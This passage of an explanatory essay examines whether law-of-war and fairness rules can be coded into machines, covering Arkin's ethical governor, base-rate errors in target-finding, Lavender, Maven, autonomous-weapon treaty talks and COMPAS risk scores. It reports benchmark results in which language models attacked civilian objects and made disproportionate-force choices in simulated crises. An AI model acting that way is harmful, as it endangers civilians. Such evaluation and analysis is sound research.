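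The constraint does not rule out either B or C. Both fleets make everyone safer than before, but B does more for the people who chose to travel by car and C does more for the people they endanger. A good argument for C is that drivers and passengers bring the heavy, fast object onto the street. The last part of Rule 9 also supports C, though it was written for emergencies, not for statistical risk. The argument for B is that passengers might refuse to use C, as Bonnefon and colleagues' participants said they would refuse a car that sacrificed them. Refusal seems less likely with C, because its passengers are still much safer than in an ordinary car and the car is never programmed to sacrifice them.

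Neither the surveys nor the safety tests give a number for this choice. Under Rule 12 of the German code, guidance on programming should be as transparent as possible, communicated to the public and reviewed by an independent body. For a planner like the Munich one, that would mean publishing the weights, the risk limit and the resulting injuries in each group, so that a cyclists' association could object to a particular number before the cars are on the road.

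## Writing the law of war into a weapon

Weapon designers have more law to start from than car designers, who have no treaty or statute setting how much risk a car may put on a cyclist to spare its passenger. The law of war already sets the conditions an attack must meet, and a programmer could try to translate its rules one by one. The main text is a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes. States that never joined the treaty must still obey any of its rules that have become customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from the practice of states that the ban on excessive civilian harm is one such rule, in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

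### What an attacker has to establish

The rule of distinction depends on who and what counts as military. The Protocol defines a civilian roughly as anyone who does not belong to an armed force, and an attacker who is in doubt must treat a person as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building is a legitimate target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using a school for military purposes, the school counts as civilian.

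Fighters have some protection too. Nobody may attack a person who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or whose wounds have left them defenceless, as long as that person does not commit a hostile act or try to escape. A pilot who bails out of a crashing aircraft is protected on the way down, but a paratrooper is not, even though both would look much alike on camera.

Under the rule of proportionality, attackers may weigh only a "concrete and direct" military advantage against civilian harm. The rules on precautions require them to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed.

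| Rule | What a machine would have to observe | What it would have to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction between people | Uniforms, weapons and conduct over time | Whether this person is a lawful target now, and how much doubt remains |
| Distinction between objects | What the enemy is using the building for | Whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage |
| Protection of the surrendering and wounded | Gestures, injuries, attempts to flee or fight on | Whether the person intends to surrender or can still fight |
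| Proportionality | Who is nearby, including people indoors | Expected harm, expected advantage, and whether the harm is excessive |
| Precautions | Changes at the target until the last moment | Which weapon, time and aiming point would do the least harm |

The last row suits a computer best, since computers are good at searching through options. The other rows depend on things that no sensor detects directly, such as a person's intentions or a target's value to the attacker's plans.

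### How the ethical governor decides

The best-known attempt to program these rules is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. His group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for a simulated drone, with funding from the US Army. When the drone's ordinary control software issues a command to fire, the governor checks the command before it reaches the weapons.

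The governor stores rules as constraints, which either prohibit lethal force or oblige the drone to use it. One prohibition protects cultural property. It applies whenever this condition is true:

*TargetDiscriminated* AND *TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

"Discriminated" means the system has identified the target. The system stores constraints from the law of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. It stores orders for a particular mission in short-term memory. These orders can add prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a set zone, or obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".

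The governor then works through four steps:

1. It checks whether the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. The perception system supplies a class, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty, which has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks every active prohibition. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack. If there is none, the drone holds its fire.
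4. It searches for a proportionate way to attack, and blocks the attack if it cannot find one.

The third step is stricter than the law, which allows a soldier to attack a lawful target even when no order requires it. It also means that the commander who writes the obligation, rather than the drone, decides which kinds of target are worth attacking.

The fourth step begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The governor tries each release position that would work, discards those that violate a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage that the others would cause. It keeps the position with the lowest estimate and compares that estimate with the target's military necessity, which people have rated from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 justifies low damage, a 3 or 4 justifies medium damage, and a 5 justifies high damage. If the estimate is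 too high, the governor moves on to a less effective weapon and repeats the search. Arkin's group describes the ratings and the weapon data as hypothetical.

### What the simulation demonstrated

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The control software proposed firing, as the researchers had set it to do for every identified enemy. The governor detected that the soldiers were near the cemetery, a cultural landmark, and blocked the attack.

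In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The mission orders obliged the drone to attack convoys, and no prohibition applied. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and found one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi. Targets in the area had a necessity rating of 2, so the governor classed these possible deaths as low collateral damage and allowed the attack.

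The prototype's numbers give reason to doubt that result. The bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance but endangered civilians only within 20 feet, and the drone carried four. If each missile had an independent chance of success, firing all four would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, chance of destroying the convoy. Somebody ought to decide whether the bomb's extra 31 percentage points justify endangering the people in the taxi. The published algorithm never compares the two weapons, because it stops at the first one that passes.

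The simulation showed that software can reliably block an attack when it already has the relevant facts. Arkin's group had only specified how a drone would get those facts. The group called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research, and had yet to determine how the governor would use outside intelligence to update its certainty. If a target surrenders or is wounded, the algorithm has the drone change the person's status to non-combatant and ask friendly forces to take a prisoner, but neither scenario tested this. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback" from the Department of Defense on whether it will use the work.

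### Calm machines and frightened soldiers

Arkin built the governor because human soldiers sometimes commit crimes. His evidence includes a report by the US Surgeon General's Office on the battlefield ethics of American troops in Iraq. A robot would not take revenge for a dead friend. It also has no right of self-defence, so its designers could program it to let itself be destroyed rather than endanger a civilian. Arkin admits that nobody can guarantee designers would do this, but he argues that an ethical design requires it. He says he is convinced that such machines can behave more ethically than human soldiers can.

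Part of this argument fits what soldiers report. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* summarises a 2016 meeting of about 20 military, academic and government experts, which the ICRC helped to organise. The experts explained that troops ambushed in a town often can't raise their heads to look for civilians without being shot. They fire at the source of the attack to get out alive, usually with no chance to weigh the harm to anyone else. A machine that didn't need to protect itself would have time to look for civilians.

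In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) argues against the proposal on the grounds that machines don't understand what they see well enough. Sensors, he argues, can establish that something is a human being but not much more. An Israeli munition called Harpy, for example, dives on radars that its database does not list as friendly, but can't tell whether a radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on a school roof. He also argues that the law defines civilians only by exclusion, which gives a programmer nothing to turn into code. His last objection is that machines lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to interpret an ambiguous scene. The governor depends on other systems, not yet built, to solve all of these problems.

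Sharkey's argument about sensors has aged the most. In 2012 he expected only limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but image-recognition software now routinely picks out people, vehicles and rifles. The lack of a definition also matters less to a system that learns from examples. His argument about context has lasted better. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, gives the example of telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, which depends on what the person intends. A man who runs towards a patrol may be attacking it or asking for help, and a sharper picture would not settle which.

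Sharkey also objects to Arkin's choice of words. Arkin's design includes "guilt", a number that rises each time people report a violation, until the machine stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. He is right that "guilt" could mislead a politician into thinking the robot has a conscience, but a mechanism that disarms a drone after repeated errors could still be worth having.

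Arkin's claim is comparative, so it could be true of a machine that makes many mistakes if soldiers make more. Testing it would require measuring both in similar conditions. The comparison would also have to include the people who give the machine its orders. The governor lets operators override its constraints, so an officer who got past the safeguards could still use the machine for revenge. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order without having been programmed to do so.

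### The arithmetic of finding fighters

Even a machine with very good perception can select mostly wrong targets. Suppose it searches for fighters in a city of 100,000 people, where the base rate, the share of people who are fighters, is 1 per cent. It correctly flags 95 per cent of the 1,000 fighters, and its false positive rate, the share of civilians it wrongly flags, is 5 per cent. It therefore flags 950 fighters and 4,950 of the 99,000 civilians, so only 16 per cent of the 5,900 people flagged are fighters.

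In general,

share of flagged people who are fighters = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of fighters the machine catches and *f* is the false positive rate. With a low base rate, the second term in the denominator dominates, so reducing *f* helps far more than increasing *s*.

| Change to the example | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share who are fighters |
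|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| The machine catches every fighter | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of civilians | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of civilians | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| It searches only a district of 2,000 people, of whom 400 are fighters | 380 | 80 | 83% |

The last row uses the original machine. It does better in the district because the base rate there is 20 per cent instead of 1. Searching a smaller area does not raise the share by itself, since the share would still be 16 per cent in a district where 1 per cent of people are fighters. The improvement comes from the intelligence that led the army to this district, and it disappears if the intelligence is wrong. The army also gives up looking for the 600 fighters who are elsewhere.

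A second check could also help. If another system with the same error rates examined the 5,900 people, and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, about 900 fighters and 250 civilians would remain, so 78 per cent would be fighters. But independence is hard to achieve. A farmer carrying a rifle to protect his goats may look like a fighter to both systems, and perhaps to a tired analyst.

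At the governor's first step, a designer might mistake the machine's 95 per cent success rate for its certainty about each person it flags, and set the threshold at 90 per cent. All 5,900 flagged people would pass, although five in six are civilians. A correct measure has to include the base rate, which nobody knows precisely in a war. The law also does not specify how much doubt is too much. In the fourth row of the table, nearly one flagged person in ten is a civilian, and whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether that is acceptable. Once a machine works with probabilities, the treaty's seemingly hard constraint of distinction contains a number that someone must choose, as the ban on pushing people off the bridge did.

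The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, though they can question a person before they shoot and they do not screen a whole city. A weapon that fires at incoming missiles largely avoids the problem because almost nothing else approaches a ship at that speed. The label "fighter" was also a simplification, since some of the 950 may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a civilian who joined an attack last week may be protected today.

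### Whether proportionality can be computed

Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that will harm the fewest civilians, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In his example, better software might mean that a strike near a school with 200 children kills 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is whether to strike at all. The governor calculates an answer to the easy problem, but for the hard one it only looks up a limit that people have entered in a table.

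That limit is hard to calculate partly because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Gisel quotes a review of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which described the comparison as one "between unlike quantities and values". A formula is still possible, as it is for jail and crime, but someone would have to decide how much military advantage a civilian life is worth.

Military advantage is also hard to assess in advance because it depends on a wider plan. The experts generally agreed that every civilian life counts the same, with a possible exception for medical staff. But they thought destroying the same kind of tank could justify more incidental deaths in one war than in another. The advantage of killing an enemy commander depends on how easily the enemy can replace him and whether the attacker can exploit the confusion. In a fight against insurgents, the killing might even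 help the enemy.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a bridge, which he has rated 4 because enemy tanks are expected to cross it at noon. At eleven the tanks take another road. Most of the reason for the attack is gone, but the drone's camera still shows the same bridge and the same three civilians beside it. To apply the rule correctly, the drone would need information about why the commander wanted the bridge destroyed and about the tanks' change of route.

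Experienced people disagree even with the same facts. One of the experts described a hypothetical strike expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, along with two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and felt there was no straight answer. Others had put the same case to different armies and received radically different answers. A program that learns from agreed cases, as GenEth does, would have few cases to learn from here except the extreme ones.

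The best reply is that commanders already use numbers. According to Gisel, various armies have standing orders that require an officer to get a superior's approval if expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. In recent conflicts that number has fallen from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero. Some armies also use a matrix that ranks both the advantage and the harm as low, medium or high. They immediately rule out an attack with low advantage and high harm as excessive. If officers can use a matrix to judge an attack, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't.

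The casualty thresholds support this reply less than they seem to, because they determine who decides, not what the decision should be. A strike below the threshold could still be excessive if it is expected to kill one civilian for a trivial gain, and a strike above it could be lawful. In coalitions, a country without such a rule has sometimes flown the mission in place of one that would have needed higher approval. The matrices support the reply better, but they settle only some combinations and leave others to a more senior officer. Many of the experts valued the tools as support for a commander's decision, not as a replacement for it.

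Arkin's table of necessity and damage looks much like one of these matrices, except that every cell contains a verdict and none refers the case to a person. It would be simple to add cells that do, and the machine could then block clearly excessive attacks and pass contested ones to a commander. The reply therefore succeeds for a machine that restrains people, but not for one that has to settle contested cases alone, unless an army is willing to fix its exchange rate in advance and keep the rating of every target up to date.

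### Tests of language models

A language model can read a description of a situation and give a verdict in words, so it doesn't need such a table. Armies are considering these models for planning and advice, and researchers have begun to test how well the models follow the law of war.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as participants in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions and lasting several turns. It counted attacks on civilian objects and on objects with both civilian and military uses, and measured how many civilian casualties each model would tolerate. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The researchers had not adapted the models for military use, so the results show the danger of using an ordinary product for targeting but not how well a specialised system could perform.

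*WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for legal compliance, at 92.0 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a device in the field, scored 31.0 per cent. The gap matters because a weapon without a reliable connection to a data centre may have to carry a small model. Of the violations, 38 per cent involved disproportionate force, 27 per cent attacks on protected sites and 19 per cent indiscriminate attacks on civilians. The strongest models made few crude errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several tactical objectives, roughly the kind of difficulty Sharkey would have expected.

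The two tests differ too much in design to show how fast models are improving. The scores also do not settle Arkin's claim, because testing it would require scores for officers who faced the same scenarios. Answers about proportionality are also hard to mark, because the marker needs a correct answer and Gisel's experts could not always supply one.

*WARBENCH* found no connection between how often models refused to take part in scenarios and how well they complied with the law when they did take part. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, though these were as violent as the scenarios set elsewhere. An army therefore could not rely on a model's occasional refusals as evidence of good legal judgement.

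## AI targeting in use and the rules states have agreed

Armies already use AI in decision-support systems, which nominate targets for a person to approve, and in autonomous weapons, which attack by themselves. The best-known systems, Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System, are decision-support systems. The treaty talks in Geneva are about autonomous weapons, for which there is much less public evidence.

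### Lavender

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from one investigation, *'Lavender'*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told him that the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The program learned from data on known members and searched surveillance data for people who resembled them. Sharing a messaging group with a known member could raise a person's score, as could often changing phones or addresses, which civilians who flee their homes also do.

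The army set the score above which a person became a possible target, and lowering that score made the list longer. According to the officers, the list reached about 37,000 names early in the war. About two weeks in, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. After that, the officers said, a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

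If the sample was representative, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so a false positive rate of under 0.2 per cent would have produced that many errors. Confirming that the target is a man removes the women from the list, but not the men who are there by mistake.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counted as correct. One source said the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, such as civil defence workers, whom he did not consider fighters. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a fighter, the real error rate was higher.

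The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter and more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The *New York Times* reported separately, in December 2024, that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Commanders, not Lavender, set these limits, so better predictions would have changed who was on the list but not how many civilian deaths the army accepted for each target.

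The Israeli military denies the central claim, and told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify fighters or predict whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The denial is hard to accept in full, because the *Guardian* also reported that an Israeli intelligence officer told a conference in February 2023 how his unit used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from known ones. But his talk does not confirm the 37,000 names, the 10 per cent error rate or the 20 seconds, which still rest on Abraham's sources.

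### Maven

American officers talk about Maven more openly. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the company Palantir builds the current system. The system puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, where image-recognition software marks possible vehicles and buildings. An operator who agrees with a mark passes the object on as a possible target. The software can then suggest which aircraft or gun should strike it, and a commander decides.

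The main effect of AI targeting is speed. In a 2024 article for Bloomberg, Katrina Manson quoted a targeting officer who said they could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Maven was less accurate than soldiers, who recognised a tank about 84 per cent of the time. Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and about 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since then.

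Maven also appears to do more than it used to. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that the system, which now includes Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets for the American campaign against Iran and ranked them by importance. Ranking targets requires an estimate of the military advantage of destroying each one, which recognising a tank in a picture does not.

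### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. With autonomous final guidance, the pilot selects a vehicle on the video screen, and software then tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even after the link is lost. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

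A person still selects the target, so a drone that can do only this is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even if the crew climb out with their hands up after the pilot has locked on.

Several reports describe drones that can select or attack targets on their own. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone finds and selects targets by itself, though Ukraine is not a neutral source on Russian weapons. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, which it said could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anybody in that mode, and the manufacturer said that the drone can't attack unless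 an operator gives the command.

Outsiders can rarely settle such claims. Wreckage may contain a processor powerful enough to recognise vehicles, but it seldom shows whether the software or a pilot chose the target on that flight. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in an attack.

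News agencies describe the use of autonomous weapons differently. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, countries already use weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists as saying that such drones are in use in a few places, and adds that they are not widely used. AFP's statement is defensible if it includes older weapons, such as the Harpy, which attacks radars, and ships' defences against missiles. For drones that target people or vehicles, the evidence better supports the Associated Press's more cautious account.

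### What American policy requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari (2026) still cites the 2023 version in a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets.

The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, although many people read the phrase that way. A commander might, for example, launch a munition set to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next 20 minutes. She has judged that tanks are lawful targets, that civilians are unlikely to be in the valley, and that the situation won't change much in that time, but she has not assessed any particular tank. Her decision could still satisfy the directive, because American officials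 have told the Geneva talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

The directive requires an autonomous weapon to attack only within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Some types are exempt, including weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks while an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Governments that follow these procedures can therefore still deploy a weapon that chooses whom to kill.

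### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This gap mattered in a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second exception in a statement on 26 February. He objected to using today's models in autonomous weapons because they are not reliable enough, but he did not object to such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on making the models more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use what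 they buy.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

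The Pentagon has a good argument that the government should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army could hardly plan around suppliers who each had their own rules of war. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions. But a company also has a reason to refuse to sell its product for a use in which it knows the product fails, as a tyre maker might refuse to sell car tyres for an aircraft. The Pentagon's assurance also did not rule out the disputed use, because neither the law of war nor the directive requires a person to approve each target.

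OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. Under the terms it published, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes in policy can't loosen this restriction. But the clause prohibits little, since the current policy permits autonomous weapons. OpenAI's decision to run the models only in the cloud may restrict their use more, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a data centre.

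### What the expert group agreed

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on what it called "a set of elements of an instrument". The elements are not binding, and the group did not decide what kind of instrument they might become.

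The group describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the other elements at a meeting recorded in an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These elements affirm that the law of war applies, require human judgement and control, call for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and address responsibility.

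The words "capable of" are important. In another session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair said the group had considered and rejected definitions based on what a system is designed to do. On his reading, a drone that can hunt for its own targets counts as an autonomous weapon even if its makers intended a pilot to choose them. This partly avoids the problem with wreckage, since it is easier to show what a drone could do than what it did on a particular flight.

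He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves, from a category within which the system selects targets. The targets in the commander's valley example would be a category, because she named a type of vehicle and left the munition to find them.

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that nobody can be sure before an attack which parts belong to an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon, while the final text requires only that the parts operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, an analytical program may process the data, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire, so the combination can change from one attack to the next. Under the final text, software like Maven could count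 as a component if its output went straight to a weapon, and states might have to review its legality as they do for new weapons.

Several governments accepted the text only because it committed them to little. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the word "must" in the elements reflects states' existing obligations, and that human judgement and control do not mean constant direct control of a weapon. Austria supported the text but complained, when the chair presented it, that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The United States sought flexibility in the parts about human judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

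### A vote for a treaty and a conference without one

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

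The convention's members met in Geneva three weeks later to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States had already proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, but the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted the work finished within a year.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the expert group has two years to elaborate an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

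Both descriptions are accurate. The group now has to draft an instrument, starting from a text that every member has accepted. But the states that opposed a treaty in October can still block one in 2028.

### The arguments over a binding treaty

About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also support binding rules, and the ICRC's proposals are the most specific. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit others to targeting objects that are military by nature. It would also prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control.

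The first two rules would remove many of the judgements that machines make badly. A tank or a missile battery is military by nature, whereas a bridge or a farmhouse becomes a target only because of how the enemy uses it. A weapon that may attack only tanks does not have to distinguish a farmer with a rifle from a fighter or recognise that somebody wants to surrender. It could still kill civilians beside the tank or a surrendering crew, so a commander would have to judge those risks before launch.

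Austria warned that without common rules, states would develop many national interpretations that undermine the law they all claim to follow. For example, another army could adopt the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and mean much less by it.

Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions. It told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines. Turkey opposes using the group's work as a basis for a treaty. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told *Excélsior* is deliberately ambiguous.

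A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market already breaks existing law, but the law does not specify how long a weapon may search unsupervised, how large an area it may cover or how sure it must be before it fires. A treaty could set limits like these. There is good reason to vary them with the setting, since an hour of searching is much safer in the open sea than in a town, but that doesn't justify leaving them all to the state that wants to use the weapon.

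The more serious difficulty is that major military powers might not join a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 1997 a group of states bypassed the consensus rule and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The ban still greatly reduced the use of mines. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, so even members may abandon a treaty when they feel threatened. Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check, because a software update can let a drone choose targets without its pilot.

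Even the Red Cross's proposals would not clearly cover Lavender as Abraham's sources described it, because an officer approved each name. If states ban autonomous weapons that target people, an army could comply by having a person approve each of the machine's choices in 20 seconds.

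## How risk scores inform punishment

American courts use risk assessment tools to score defendants, who have lawyers, unlike the people on a military target list. The tools forecast new arrests or missed court dates, as the invented bail program did. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, found courts using such scores at every stage from bail to release.

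A risk score that suits one stage of a criminal case can be a bad guide at another, because each stage involves a different decision. A bail judge decides whether a defendant who has not been convicted of the charge must wait in jail for trial. A sentencing judge decides how to punish a crime, and a parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison.

### From a criminal record to a number

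The builders of a tool start with records of past defendants and what happened to them afterwards. They choose an outcome, such as a new arrest within two years, and look for the combination of facts that predicts it best. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, their survey of research on AI and judges, report that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods and not on machine learning. A common one is logistic regression, which a tool with invented weights can illustrate:

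*z* = −1.5 + 0.25 × (number of earlier arrests) + 0.8 (if the defendant is under 25)

probability of a new arrest = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A 40-year-old with two earlier arrests has a *z* of −1.0, which gives a probability of 27 per cent. A 22-year-old with the same record has a *z* of −0.2 and a probability of 45 per cent. Designers may simplify the weights. Those in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool with nine factors, seem to come from a similar regression and to have been rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

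COMPAS, the most debated tool, uses a questionnaire and the defendant's criminal file. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), the score for general recidivism (reoffending) depends mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency. The score for violent recidivism depends mainly on past violence, past non-compliance, problems with school or work, current age and age at first arrest. Race is not an input. Northpointe keeps the weights secret, but researchers who tried to reconstruct them found that the score is close to a weighted sum of its inputs.

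COMPAS can draw on up to 137 variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, warn that typing mistakes and missing answers are common when people enter so much data by hand, and that some people with long criminal histories get low scores. The training data can also be narrow. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the sample behind the pretrial scale was 2,831 felony defendants from one Michigan county. All of them had been released before trial, so the sample doesn't show how defendants whom judges kept in jail would have behaved.

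Northpointe says that its recidivism score predicts a new offence within two years, but its own 2009 study counted arrests that led to a charge. A tool trained on arrests also reflects differences in policing. Suppose 40 per cent of released defendants in each of two districts commit a crime, and the police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first district but only half in the second. The arrest rates are then 30 and 20 per cent. A tool trained on these records would correctly predict more arrests among people from the first district, and a judge could easily conclude that they are more dangerous. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, because policing affects those records less.

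COMPAS finally converts the result into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing the defendant with other offenders, so an 8 is a rank and does not mean an 80 per cent chance of arrest. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high on the scale that predicts missed court dates. The recidivism score uses the same bands. The same label can also correspond to different probabilities. In one Florida county, 61 per cent of men with a high recidivism score reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of women.

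### What a sentencing court may do with a secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS bar chart that showed a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

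Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected his appeal but limited what judges may do with COMPAS. They may treat a score as one relevant factor when they:

- divert low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative;
- assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision;
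- set the conditions of probation and supervision.

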